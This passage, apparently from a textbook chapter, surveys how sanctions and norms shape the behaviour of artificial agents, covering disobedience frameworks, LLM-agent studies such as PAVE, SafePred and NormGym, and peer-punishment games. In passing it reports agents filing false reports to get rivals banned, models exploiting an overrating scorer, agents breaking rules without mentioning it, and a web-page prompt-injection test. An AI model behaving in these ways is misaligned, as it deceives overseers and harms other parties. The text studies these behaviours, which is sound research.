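Late arrivals doubled while the fine was in force and did not fall when it ended. Uncertainty about getting caught can't explain this, because the teachers recorded every late parent.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. One is that parents learned something from the fine. Before the fine, they didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and the centre might even have refused to keep their child. When the centre announced a small fine, they concluded that nothing worse would follow.

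For example, suppose coming late is worth 15 shekels to a father. He thinks there is a 2% chance that his child will lose the place if he does. If he values the place at 1,000 shekels, his expected loss is 20, so he comes on time. Once he believes the 10-shekel fine is the worst that can happen, he comes late. When the fine ends, he still doesn't expect anything worse, so he has even less reason to hurry.

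The other explanation is that the fine changed what lateness meant. Parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they shouldn't exploit, and now they saw it as a service they could buy. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, describe this as treating a prohibition as a permission in exchange for a price. To explain why parents didn't change back, Gneezy and Rustichini have to also assume that people go on treating something as a commodity once it has had a price.

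Their data can't show which of the two explanations is right. They accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness, and mention that many American centres charge high fees and seem to have few late parents. The study covers ten centres in one part of one city, so it shows that a small fine can backfire, but not how often. In later surveys that described a similar situation, people said they would be late less often if there was a fine.

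The two explanations call for different solutions in an artificial agent. If the agent complied because it feared an unknown sanction, announcing a small fine gave it better information, and it was right to change its estimate. The institution can prevent this by stating from the start what happens to repeat offenders. But if the agent treats the fine as permission, the problem is how it represents the norm.

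### Norms as reasons of their own

A designer can give the agent a reason to comply that doesn't depend on the sanction. The simplest way is to add a fixed cost c to every violation, whether or not anybody notices it. In the train example, the commuter whose factor is 2 compares a ticket that counts as 2 with a violation that counts as 1.5 + c, so he buys the ticket if c is above 0.5. If the railway dismissed all its inspectors, the expected fine would drop to 0, and he would keep buying tickets only if c were above 2. The fixed cost also distinguishes a fine from a fee, because the agent incurs c only when it breaks a norm.

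However, even with c, the agent will still violate the norm if it can gain enough by doing so. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described a stronger kind of reason to comply, which he called an exclusionary reason. Someone who accepts a norm in this way leaves some considerations out of the decision instead of weighing them against the norm. For example, a passenger might ignore the money he could save by riding without a ticket but still take an emergency into account.

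A programmer could express this in Winikoff and colleagues' method by having the agent prefer the plan to comply unless the plan to violate had a particular valuing, such as "prevents an injury". Saving money would not be a permitted exception, so the size of the fine would no longer affect the decision. The agent would still need to know the fine to plan for the consequences when it made an exception.

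The list of exceptions to a norm has to be long enough that the agent won't obey the norm while somebody gets hurt, but not so long that the agent can find an excuse for almost any violation.

### When a knowing violation may be right

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, define disobedience as intentionally violating a norm. They distinguish four kinds, which an institution should treat differently:

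| Kind | Example | Does the violator want others to know? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | no | sanction it and check whether monitoring needs to improve |
| Exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | indifferent | record the violation, but waive or reduce the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists post images that a platform bans, to get the ban changed | yes | sanction it and record the protest as a reason to review the norm |
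| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show that he can afford the fines | yes | sanction it and ignore it when reviewing the norm |

A violation by mistake belongs to none of these kinds. The institution might respond with a milder sanction and clearer information about the norm.

The exception is the clearest case of a violation that may be right. Another case is a robot guide dog that disobeys its owner's command to cross at a green light because it has detected a car running the red light. The philosopher Bernard Gert called a violation strongly justifiable if all impartial, reasonable agents would publicly allow it, and weakly justifiable if only some would. Slavkovik and colleagues consider the violations by the guide dog and the emergency taxi strongly justifiable, but not those by the taxi that does it to save time or the owner who shows off.

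An agent can use their distinction to test its own violations. It disobeys directly because it is unlikely to be observed or because the sanction is worth accepting, whereas the chance of being observed makes no difference to an exception. The agent can therefore repeat its calculation with a detection probability of 1. A passenger who saves 4 by not buying a ticket, with a 5% chance of a fine of 60, would buy the ticket if detection were certain, so his violation is direct disobedience. The taxi would still speed to the hospital. A rich owner who doesn't mind paying the fine would pass this test too, so the agent also needs a justification that doesn't depend on its own gain.

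The purpose of a norm can justify violating it. Slavkovik and colleagues cite an argument by Singh and Singh that an agent has a duty to violate a norm if following it would damage the value the norm serves. The guide dog obeys commands so that its owner can walk safely, and obeying a command to walk into the path of a car would defeat that purpose. An agent that has learned a norm only from sanctions can't use this argument, because it doesn't know what the norm is for. It could still make an exception to prevent a serious and obvious harm.

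### Weighing reasons to disobey

Slavkovik and colleagues also propose a way for the agent to choose, based on work by the philosopher Chris Tucker. The agent compares its options in pairs and gives every reason two weights. The justifying weight measures how strongly a reason supports an option, and the requiring weight measures how strongly it counts against the alternative. For example, the good that a large donation would do may justify giving the money without requiring it.

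An option A is acceptable compared with B if the justifying weight for A is at least as large as the requiring weight for B. A is required if its requiring weight is larger than the justifying weight for B. Slavkovik and colleagues illustrate this with the banned images. The platform's ban on nudity also covers videos that teach people to examine their breasts for cancer, and pictures that help to make breastfeeding more accepted. An agent can obey the ban, post the images secretly, or post them openly as a protest and accept the sanction. These are the weights for protesting compared with obeying:

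| Reason | In favour of | Justifying weight | Requiring weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | protesting | 3 | 2 |
| Pressure to change the norm | protesting | 3 | 2 |
| Taking an open stand | protesting | 2 | 1 |
| Avoiding a ban from the platform | obeying | 2 | 2 |
| Keeping up general compliance | obeying | 2 | 1 |

Protesting has a total justifying weight of 8 and a requiring weight of 5, while obeying has a justifying weight of 4 and a requiring weight of 3. Protesting is acceptable because its justifying weight is at least as great as the requiring weight of obeying, and it is required because its requiring weight is greater than the justifying weight of obeying. Protesting is also better than posting secretly, which would put little pressure on the platform to change its rule.

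Small differences in the weights can change the conclusion. If maintaining general compliance had a justifying weight of 3 instead of 2, the total for obeying would be 5, so obeying would also be acceptable and protesting would no longer be required. The agent would then use a third weight, which ranks acceptable options by how desirable they are. The numbers are illustrative, and Slavkovik and colleagues don't explain how an agent should obtain them. Separating the two weights is still useful, because an agent that calculates a single score can't distinguish a violation it may commit from one it must commit.

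### How the institution sees the violation

The agent also has to consider how the institution will classify the agent's behavior. In Slavkovik and colleagues' design, the institution first checks whether the agent broke a norm, then compares the agent's explanation with the available evidence. If no evidence supports the explanation, the institution treats the violation as direct disobedience and imposes the sanction. A taxi that speeds to a hospital should therefore keep its sensor records and report the emergency, preferably before anyone asks.

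For a protest to count as civil disobedience, the agent has to declare it publicly, explain why the norm should change, and show that it accepts the sanction. An agent that hides a violation and calls it a protest only after being caught does not qualify.

A waiver doesn't change the norm or erase the violation. Slavkovik and colleagues keep the norms separate from the policy for enforcing them, so the record still shows that the taxi was speeding. If taxis often need the same exception, the institution can see that and consider rewriting the norm.

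They have not implemented the design, and it covers only one set of norms. It also leaves out whistleblowing, in which someone violates privacy rules to reveal a danger to the public, sometimes anonymously. The institution in their design classifies every case without error, and they leave the right to contest its decisions to future work.

An agent with a good reason to violate a norm may still receive a sanction. Suppose the fine for speeding is 100, a camera detects every violation on the road to the hospital, and the authority accepts 90% of genuine emergencies. The taxi's expected fine is 100 × 0.1 = 10. It can plan for this, but its decision to speed should not depend on the fine. If getting the passenger to hospital sooner is worth the extra danger to other people on the road, the taxi should speed even if it expects to pay the whole fine.

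## Telling language-model agents what a violation leads to

Most of the agents described so far need a programmer to write each norm in a formal language or attach its consequences to a plan by hand. A language model, which learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can read the ticket norm as an ordinary sentence. It can also name consequences that nobody listed, such as an embarrassing scene with the inspector. But a sentence about a fine has no fixed effect on the model's decision, whereas a penalty in AOPL-P always adds to a plan's total.

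### A proposal from 2024

Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024), in *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, proposed using language models to reason about norms. They started from a common four-module design for language-model agents: a profile of the agent's role, a memory of its experiences, a planner that breaks tasks into smaller ones, and a module that turns decisions into actions. In their proposal, the planner also works out which norms apply and recognises sanctions, such as a telling-off. The memory stores newly discovered norms, so the model doesn't have to be retrained for each one, and the action module picks an action that complies.

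In the proposal's example, a robot called Rosie looks after a child under three. The child asks for a large pair of scissors to cut paper. Rosie asks a language model trained on childcare whether fetching them would violate any norms. The model finds two violations, so Rosie asks it for an alternative and offers to fetch safety scissors if the child's mother agrees. Rosie stores what it learned about scissors so that it needn't ask next time. The proposal also mentions asking a model what the punishments for a violation are, but in this example Rosie only looks for a way to comply.

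Researchers have since built several parts of this proposal. It called for studies of how sanctions help norms emerge, and all three researchers behind it later worked on one. That study, *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), is a preliminary comparison of punishment strategies, and *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) cites it. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents decide using what they learn about the others and the norm their group has adopted. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes agents that formed norms through conversation, including norms about punishing those who fail to punish. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can recognise norms and violations in stories told with text and images. Other systems now store past sanctions or check an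 action before the agent takes it.

### In the instructions

The simplest way to tell an agent about a consequence is to put it in the prompt, the text the model receives before it acts. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of putting a list of safety rules there, using an agent based on GPT-4o that operates a computer by reading the screen and then clicking or typing. In WASP, a test in which attackers hide instructions in web pages, the rules raised the share of tasks in which the agent complied with the rules from 55% to 89%. In OS-Harm, which covers everyday desktop programs, the share rose from 87% to 92%. The share of tasks the agent completed fell from 63% to 62% in WASP and from 22% to 17% in OS-Harm.

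This shows that written rules can improve compliance, but it doesn't test written sanctions. The purchasing assistants described earlier are better evidence about sanctions, and some of them complied less when the prompt mentioned a fine.

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, researchers warned agents in their prompts that they could be banned for violating norms. Some of the agents had been trained on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with the norms. Those agents still violated the norms much more often than agents trained on good advice and secure code. In two of the three simulated environments, they also filed false reports to get their competitors banned.

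### In a memory of past sanctions

An agent that joins an existing group may have no list of the group's norms in its prompt. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café, where the other agents follow a norm it doesn't know. The norm might concern which exit to use or what shape a queue should have. All 50 norms in the test are arbitrary, so the newcomer can't recall them from training. An agent that violates the norm loses reward and is marked with a red X for one step.

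At each step, the newcomer sees what everyone is doing and who has a red X. It chooses a move and updates a short description of what it thinks the norm is. Its prompt contains the last ten steps and a permanent record of the violations it has seen. After 200 steps, the researchers freeze the description and give the newcomer new tasks.

Claude Opus 5 completed 55% of these tasks without a violation, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 44%. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the true norm, it completed 91% without a violation. This model can therefore follow most of the norms once it has them in writing, and its main difficulty is working out what to write in its memory. The comparison shows how much a correct entry helps, but not how much the memory itself contributes.

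The descriptions improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, although the agents continued to violate the norms. An agent's description improved most after its own violations, less after other agents' violations, and almost never after it saw someone comply. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol's description included a norm that required agents to keep a certain distance from members of other groups. The agent saw 173 moves that broke this supposed norm and drew no sanction, but it changed its description only after receiving a sanction itself.

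The memory's design may be partly responsible. The permanent record contains only violations, so behaviour that brought no sanction disappears from the prompt after ten steps. However, the 173 moves took place over 56 steps, so about 30 of them should have been in the prompt at any time. A designer could add behaviour that brought no sanction to the permanent record and have an ordinary program compare each proposed norm with that record.

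### Assessing a violation before acting

A designer can also make the agent assess a violation in a separate step before it acts. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents in a simulated town. The architecture is named after its four stages: perception, assessment, verdict and emulation.

In the perception stage, a language model turns the scene into a fixed set of fields. These record whether an authority is in sight and how far away it is, what nearby agents are doing, and any hazards or pressures, each with a distance and a severity from 1 to 100.

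In the assessment stage, the model gives five scores, also from 1 to 100:

| Score | What it measures | Guidance in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | the risk that someone detects and sanctions the violation | 5–15 with no authority in sight, 70–95 with one within three tiles |
| What others do | the share of nearby agents that comply | 50 if there is nobody to observe |
| What others expect | how strongly the agent believes others think one ought to comply | depends on the agent's rules and personality |
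| Benefit | how useful the violation would be to the agent | 5–20 in routine conditions |
| Legitimacy | whether the situation justifies the violation | 75–100 only if it clearly passes three tests |

The three tests for a legitimate violation are that complying would cause real harm, that the violation is the smallest one that would work, and that no compliant action would achieve the same result. Neither being late for a meeting nor seeing other people break the rule passes any of these tests.

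In the verdict stage, the agent must comply if legitimacy is below its personal threshold, regardless of the other scores. If legitimacy reaches the threshold, the model weighs the other four scores and decides. The model sets each agent's threshold once, from a description of its personality. For example, a cautious pharmacist has a threshold of 70, and a risk-taking fashion designer has one of 40.

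In the emulation stage, the model plans the agent's actions. An agent that violates one rule must still follow the others. For example, an agent escaping a fire can cross at a red light but can't take a parked bicycle. Nearby agents then receive a short description of what they could see, and this description affects their score for what others do.

One agent, Carlos, has a legitimacy threshold of 65 for breaking a norm. While he was chatting in a café, legitimacy was 8. When a fire broke out two tiles away, it rose to 91 because obeying a one-way street would have taken him back through the burning kitchen, so he went the wrong way. By the time he was fifteen tiles from the fire, legitimacy had fallen to 42 and he followed the rules again.

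The five scores leave out two important consequences. The risk score measures the chance of a sanction but not its size, so a fine of 5 and a fine of 500 could get the same score. No score measures the harm a violation might do to others. Someone who crosses on red may cause an accident, but the first legitimacy test covers only the harm that complying would cause.

### The simulated town

The town, VoVille, is a modified version of Smallville, an earlier simulation of language-model agents. Ten agents first walk around it to learn the streets, so they know the legal routes. Yehia and colleagues then tested three scenarios, running each five times:

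- A fire breaks out in a café with eight agents inside, while two others are far away.
- The same fire breaks out, but traffic officers at two points on the route tell people to wait or turn round.
- Two commuters who are 15 minutes late see scripted characters cross on red. On the second day, an officer stands nearby.

With GPT-4o, agents near the fire chose to violate a traffic rule in 81% of their decisions, compared with 12% for agents with the older Smallville design. The table gives the other main GPT-4o results, including those for a version of PAVE without the legitimacy threshold.

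| Behaviour | PAVE | PAVE without the threshold | Older design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates an unrelated rule during the fire | 2% | 21% | 31% |
| Obeys an officer during the fire | 94% | 78% | 16% |
| Copies the jaywalkers when late, with no officer | 4% | 39% | 58% |

PAVE agents complied again about four time steps after leaving the area of the fire, and the two distant agents never violated a rule. Smaller models did worse, and with GPT-4o-mini, agents obeyed the officers only 71% of the time. Thirty people who read excerpts from the runs rated PAVE's output 5.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.4 for the older design.

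The comparison with the older design doesn't test how well PAVE weighs consequences. Agents with the older design rate events by how socially unusual they are, and they gave the fire an average importance of 29 out of 100. As a result, they mostly stayed where they were, and some waited at a red light while the café burned. Comparing PAVE with the version that lacks the threshold is fairer, and it suggests that the threshold does the most to prevent violations for convenience.

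The prompts also contain examples very close to the test scenarios. In the legitimacy prompt, a fire two tiles away with a severity of 95 scores 92, and lateness scores 12. Carlos's 91 came from a fire at that distance and severity. The results therefore show that GPT-4o can apply examples in its prompt, but not that it could judge an unfamiliar emergency. All four models in the study date from 2024, so newer ones might do better.

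The threshold is only an instruction in the prompt, although Yehia and colleagues call it a hard rule. When a late commuter crosses on red, the model either scored lateness too high or failed to apply the threshold. One line of code comparing the two numbers would rule out the second explanation.

Yehia and colleagues also describe PAVE as the first architecture designed to model when agents should break rules. This seems too strong, because in 1999 Castelfranchi and colleagues proposed agents that deliberately violate norms. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes another older framework, with social, rebellious and opportunistic agents. PAVE adds a way to do this with a language model.

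### Predicting the outcome of an action

PAVE's scores mainly describe the current situation. SafePred, by contrast, uses a second language model to predict what an action would lead to. Before the agent starts, a model extracts rules from safety documents and merges duplicates. SafePred then checks each action as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The second model describes what the screen would show next and how the action would affect the rest of the task.
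3. It lists the rules that would be violated, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score.
4. If the score is within a set limit, the agent acts. Otherwise, it reads the predicted consequences, revises its plan and proposes something else.

For example, an agent might change the version of the programming language Python on a whole computer to get one project running. Other programs that depend on the old version might then stop working.

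With SafePred, the agent complied in 99% of OS-Harm tasks and 98% of WASP tasks. It also completed more of them, 35% in OS-Harm and 98% in WASP.

The evidence that predicting long-term consequences helped is weaker. The percentages reported for OS-Harm are consistent with 100 tasks, 44 of which had long-term risks. The agent complied in 41 of those 44 tasks without long-term prediction and in all 44 with it. It completed 10 of them without long-term prediction. Chen and colleagues report that it completed 35% with long-term prediction, but their overall and short-term results imply that it completed 11, or 25%. Long-term prediction therefore seems to have prevented three violations and added one completed task.

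Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested such predictions with four newer models. In one version, the agent could ask for a prediction. In another, a compulsory check blocked actions with bad predicted outcomes. The table shows scores out of 100 for digital work tasks.

| Agent | Safety: no prediction | Safety: optional | Safety: compulsory | Completion: no prediction | Completion: compulsory |
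|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The compulsory check made all four agents safer in the digital tasks, but in simulated household tasks only Gemini completed a larger share of tasks safely. The check also used about six times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) in the digital tasks and three times as many in the household ones. *DreamGuard* (2026) also warns that this kind of look-ahead can require a lot of computation for each action. *ProbGuard* (2025) instead models the agent and its surroundings much like an MDP.

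The predictions often missed dangerous steps. Most steps are safe, so a model can miss many of the dangerous ones and still be accurate overall. Several models missed more of them when predicting further ahead.

To find out whether the agents used the predictions, Zhao and colleagues replaced the text that Qwen3.5-27B received from the compulsory check with irrelevant content. Its safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The agent may have become safer only because it did less and so had fewer chances to violate a rule. In another test, the researchers first ran each action in an isolated copy of the environment, so that the check could use the real immediate result. The safety score was 84.7, no better than with the predictions. An improvement in safety is therefore weak evidence that an agent took the predicted consequences into account.

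### Through training

Training can teach a model to predict consequences. Chen and colleagues collected 1,575 predictions from larger models and trained a small one, Qwen3-8B, on most of them. When this model made SafePred's predictions, the agent complied about as often as when the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 made them. But the training examples and the tests both came from OS-Harm, so the model may do worse on unfamiliar risks.

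In NormGym, Li and colleagues trained another small model on 33 norms and tested it on 17 others. Before training, it never completed a task without a violation. After practising both choosing permitted actions and judging other agents' actions, it succeeded 13.7% of the time. Models that practised only one of these skills succeeded at most 2% of the time. Even the trained models learned almost nothing about a norm from watching others.

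Information a model learns in training is also hard to update. If the railway doubles its fine, a designer can correct a prompt in a minute, but would have to retrain a model that had learned the old amount. Training therefore suits general skills, such as recognising who an action might harm, better than details such as the size of a fine or the frequency of inspections.

### Making the stated consequence count

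Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, compare language models with older systems that store facts and if-then rules. An older system stores each new fact it is given and can use it in every later conclusion, and a developer can trace each step. A fact in a language model's prompt affects only the current session. The model also produces its answer by predicting likely text, so nothing guarantees that the answer follows from the fact.

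A system of rules fails when it meets a case its programmers didn't foresee. If a passenger has bought a ticket on his phone and the battery dies, a BDI agent needs a plan written for that case, while a language model can suggest asking the inspector whether the passenger may show the ticket later.

A designer can combine the two by having the language model interpret the situation and an ordinary program make the choice. The prompt below illustrates this for the ticket norm. It does not come from a published system, and the amounts are made up.

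```
Describe the options for this passenger's train journey.

A passenger must have a valid ticket when the train leaves. Children under 5 are exempt, as are people of 65 or over outside peak hours. To comply, a passenger can buy a ticket for 4.

CONSEQUENCES OF RIDING WITHOUT A TICKET
If an inspector checks the trip (5% of trips):
- a fine of 60, or 120 if the passenger has been fined before
- no fine if the ticket machine is out of order
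- a duty to pay within 14 days, or lose the amount from wages
If other passengers notice:
- disapproval, and less trust from people they tell
Whether or not anybody notices:
- the railway loses the fare of 4

For each option, state:
1. whether the norm applies and whether the option violates it
2. every consequence, who bears it, and who has to notice
3. any serious harm that only a violation would prevent

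Do not calculate expected costs or choose an option.
```

The program calculates the expected fine, which is again 3 for someone with no earlier fine, and counts the railway's loss in full. Riding without a ticket costs 3 + 4w, where w is the weight given to the railway's loss. The ticket costs 4, so the program buys it if w is above 0.25. If the fine doubles, the program buys the ticket whatever w is. An exception for serious harm can be a separate rule in the code.

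The stated fine now affects the choice by a known amount, but disapproval does not, because the prompt gives it no value. The language model can still misjudge the situation, for example by reporting that a late passenger is in danger, and the program would then make an unintended exception.

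## Testing the agent and adjusting the sanctions

Suppose a company tests a driving agent in the Parking World and finds that it parks legally on each of 1,000 trips. The compliance rate alone can't show whether the agent compares the sanction with the gain, obeys every norm it recognises, or uses the legal space out of habit. To find out, a tester has to change one thing at a time, such as the norm, the sanction or the harm to others.

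### Matched trials

The table shows how four kinds of agent would respond. As before, the legal space is worth 20 points, and the forbidden one is worth 50 if the enforcer doesn't detect the violation and −100 if it does. In the first four trials, parking in the forbidden space harms nobody. The last agent gives a neighbour's losses the same weight as its own.

| Trial | Parks legally out of habit | Obeys every norm | Weighs only sanctions | Weighs sanctions and harm |
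|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 10% detection | legal | legal | forbidden | forbidden |
| Norm removed, so anyone may use either space | legal | the other space | the other space | the other space |
| Detected violation scores −400 | legal | legal | legal | legal |
| 30% detection | legal | legal | legal | legal |
| No sanction, neighbour loses 10 | legal | legal | forbidden | forbidden |
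| No sanction, neighbour loses 60 | legal | legal | forbidden | legal |

We can tell the first two agents apart by removing the norm. If an agent keeps using the legal space when both spaces are allowed, the norm was not its reason for parking there. We learn nothing from this trial about an agent that was already using the forbidden space.

The harsher sanction and the higher detection probability each reduce the expected value of the forbidden space from 35 points to 5. An agent that weighs sanctions should therefore switch in both trials. An agent that switches only when the sanction increases may be reacting to a large number without considering how likely the sanction is.

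The tester should compare the last two trials, because they differ only in the neighbour's loss. If the agent switches between them, it can't be doing so from fear of a sanction. An agent that fails this test but passes the others will ignore harm whenever it expects to escape punishment.

The effect of raising the detection probability also depends on its starting value. In this example the break-even probability is 20%, so an increase from 50% to 90% wouldn't change the choice of an agent that weighs sanctions correctly. An agent that learns from its own fines needs time to adapt to each change before the tester measures its behavior.

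A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the tester has to repeat each trial many times, each time in a new session. Detecting a change in compliance from 50% to 70% with reasonable confidence takes about 90 runs of each version of the prompt, and a change from 50% to 60% takes almost 400. Any edit to the prompt can also affect the answer, so the tester should include an edit that ought to make no difference, such as a higher fine for littering when the test concerns a different norm.

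### An experiment with stated fines

The purchasing assistants of Okamoto and colleagues come close to this design. The researchers tested twelve language models and included a version with no regulation. They also varied the wording of the rule: a command to use certified suppliers, a mention only that a regulation existed, or a statement that following it was optional but that uncertified suppliers might cost extra. The table shows the percentage of runs in which five of the models chose a certified supplier.

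| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small and unlikely fine | Regulation mentioned, no fine | Optional, large and likely fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 | 68 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96 | 84 | 72 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 18 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 19 | 27 |

A tester who looked only at the first column would consider Grok and Gemini equally reliable. The first two columns differ only in the information about enforcement. Seven of the twelve models complied less when given penalty information, some only slightly, and the other five stayed at 100%. Okamoto and colleagues, however, write that this information reduced compliance in all the models they tested.

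The last column is harder to interpret because its wording and fine both differ from those in the first column. Still, Gemini's 18% is hard to explain by cost alone, since the fine was three times the extra price of a certified supplier and the prompt described an audit as likely. Certified suppliers also delivered more slowly and offered lower quality, which may have influenced the choice.

In this experiment, the larger fines are also more likely. If a model complies more when the fine is largest, the experiment can't show whether it responded to the amount or the likelihood. Adding a small but likely fine and a large but unlikely one would separate the two effects. These conditions also keep the environmental harm the same, so they don't test whether a model would comply to prevent it.

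Across all conditions, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. The models made over 6,000 violations and mentioned the rule in their stated reasoning in 96% of them. Most violations were therefore not due to overlooking the norm. Mistral and Qwen 3.5, two of the most compliant models, were the most likely to break the rule without mentioning it, so a low rate of such violations is not a sign of obedience.

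### Testing what the agent knows

An agent that fails a matched trial may not have known the consequence, or may have known it and given it no weight. Asking the agent about the consequence separately helps distinguish these cases.

*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* tests part of this knowledge. It covers five norms: knocking before entering a room, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual, and offering a seat to the elderly. Each norm appears in six short stories, in which a character

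- follows the norm and nobody reacts,
- follows it and receives praise,
- violates it and nobody reacts,
- violates it and receives gentle advice,
- violates it and gets a scolding, or
- violates it, and someone scolds both the violator and the bystanders who did nothing.

The researchers also had GPT-4o turn each of the 30 stories into a four-panel comic strip. Five models then answered eight questions about every story and every comic. Two questions asked what the norm was and whom it applied to. The other six were yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody praised the character or punished the bystanders. Two of the researchers agreed on the correct answers, and outside evaluators who checked the answers for two of the norms agreed with at least 95% of them.

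| Model | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.75% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 97.5% | 85.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 76.7% |
| Average of all five models | 95.3% | 83.6% |

These scores look better than they are, because most of the correct answers to the yes-or-no questions are "no". Based on the design of the stories, always answering "no" would get 25 of the 36 answers for each norm right, or 69%.

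The models did worst on stories in which bystanders were also scolded, with a median accuracy of 75% for text and images combined, compared with about 96% for the other violations. This matters because a witness who expects trouble for staying silent is more likely to react, so an agent that overlooks this will underestimate its risk of being sanctioned. The models also had difficulty recognising praise in the comics, perhaps because a drawn smile or gesture is ambiguous.

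The stories describe reactions that have already happened, so the test measures whether a model recognises a sanction rather than whether it can predict one. A tester could remove the ending and ask the model what is likely to follow, who would have to notice, and who would be worse off even if nobody noticed. The models in the study are several generations old, so newer ones may score higher.

### Games with peer sanctions

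Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested how language models behave when they can punish one another. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, in which players can contribute to a common fund. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose a group with sanctions or one without. It then decided how many tokens to contribute to its group's fund. The game multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's N members, so an agent that contributed c received

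20 − c + 1.6 · (total contributions) / N

In the group with sanctions, each member received another 20 tokens that it could keep or spend to reward or punish other members. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away. If all seven agents joined this group and contributed everything, each would end the round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

An agent that contributes nothing in this group saves 20 tokens but loses its share of what those tokens would have earned the group, for a net gain of about 15.4. If each of the other six members spent one token on punishing it, it would lose 18. Even mild punishment therefore makes contributing worthwhile, as long as all six punish.

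The table compares the models with people who played a similar game in an earlier experiment. A free-rider is an agent that contributes at most five tokens.

| Player | Average contribution | Chose the group without sanctions | Free-riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 7% in the final rounds | almost none in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0.4% | 0% | 0.06 |
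| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 2% | 0% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41% | 0% | 0.50 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 72% | 69% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 52% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 30% | 0.88 |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On average, they contributed less than the ordinary models. Contributions by o1-mini collapsed over time, while those of o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort went up and down. At lower effort, o3-mini contributed roughly the same middling amount every round.

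Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation, but their results may also show that the reasoning models were aware of the consequences of free-riding. For each of the three reasoning models in the table, the share of free-riders nearly equals the share of choices in favour of the group without sanctions, as we would expect from an agent that contributes only where others can punish it. In one of its explanations, o1-mini also gives the lack of any way to enforce cooperation as its reason for contributing nothing. GPT-4o-mini chose the group without sanctions 41% of the time but never free-rode, so the threat of punishment can't have been its only reason to contribute.

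These averages can't prove that the free-riders were in the group without sanctions. A tester could find out by assigning each model to a group at random instead of letting it choose. The prompts also stated no norm that required a contribution, so free-riding violated none. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025.

### When the agent knows the sanction and violates anyway

Once the trials show that an agent knows the sanction, the enforcer can decide what to change. If the agent started complying when the sanction or the detection probability increased, the enforcer can increase either. If it started complying only when the harm increased, informing it about the harm may be more effective than a fine. If nothing made it comply, the remaining options are to physically prevent the violation, exclude the agent, or reconsider whether the norm is worth enforcing.

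An agent that multiplies the fine by its probability should treat a rare, severe fine and a frequent, mild one alike if the two products are equal. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du et al., 2026) compared two such fines while training language models. The models earned reward from an automatic scorer that sometimes overrated poor answers. An audit replaced this score with a more reliable one and deducted a fine if the answer had been overrated by too much. Audits with a 2% probability and a severe fine were barely better than no audits. Raising the probability to 20% and cutting the fine to one-tenth made a separate judge prefer the model's answers about 4 percentage points more often.

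This suggests that the frequency of audits matters more than the severity of fines, but better feedback could also explain the result. Each audit replaces the model's score with a more accurate one, so a model audited ten times as often gets ten times as many accurate scores, whether or not the fine deters it. Applying the same fines without replacing the score would show how much deterrence contributes. These models learned from penalties during training, so the result may not apply to an agent that reads about a fine in its prompt.

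Wang and colleagues found that random audits worked as well, per audit, as audits aimed at suspicious answers. Under the targeted audits, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold that triggered an audit. The enforcer may therefore lose little by auditing at random, and random audits give the agent no threshold to stay under.

### Revising sanctions from observed behaviour

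*Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) describes a program that adjusts the sanction while the system runs. The program needs an estimate of the most each type of agent would pay to violate the norm. An agent has a reason to violate the norm if that amount covers the sanction.

In one of their examples, 60% of the agents would pay up to 2, 30% would pay up to 3, and the remaining 10% would pay nothing. The highest violation rate to expect is then:

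| Sanction | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a reason to violate the norm | 100% | 90% | 90% | 30% | 0% |

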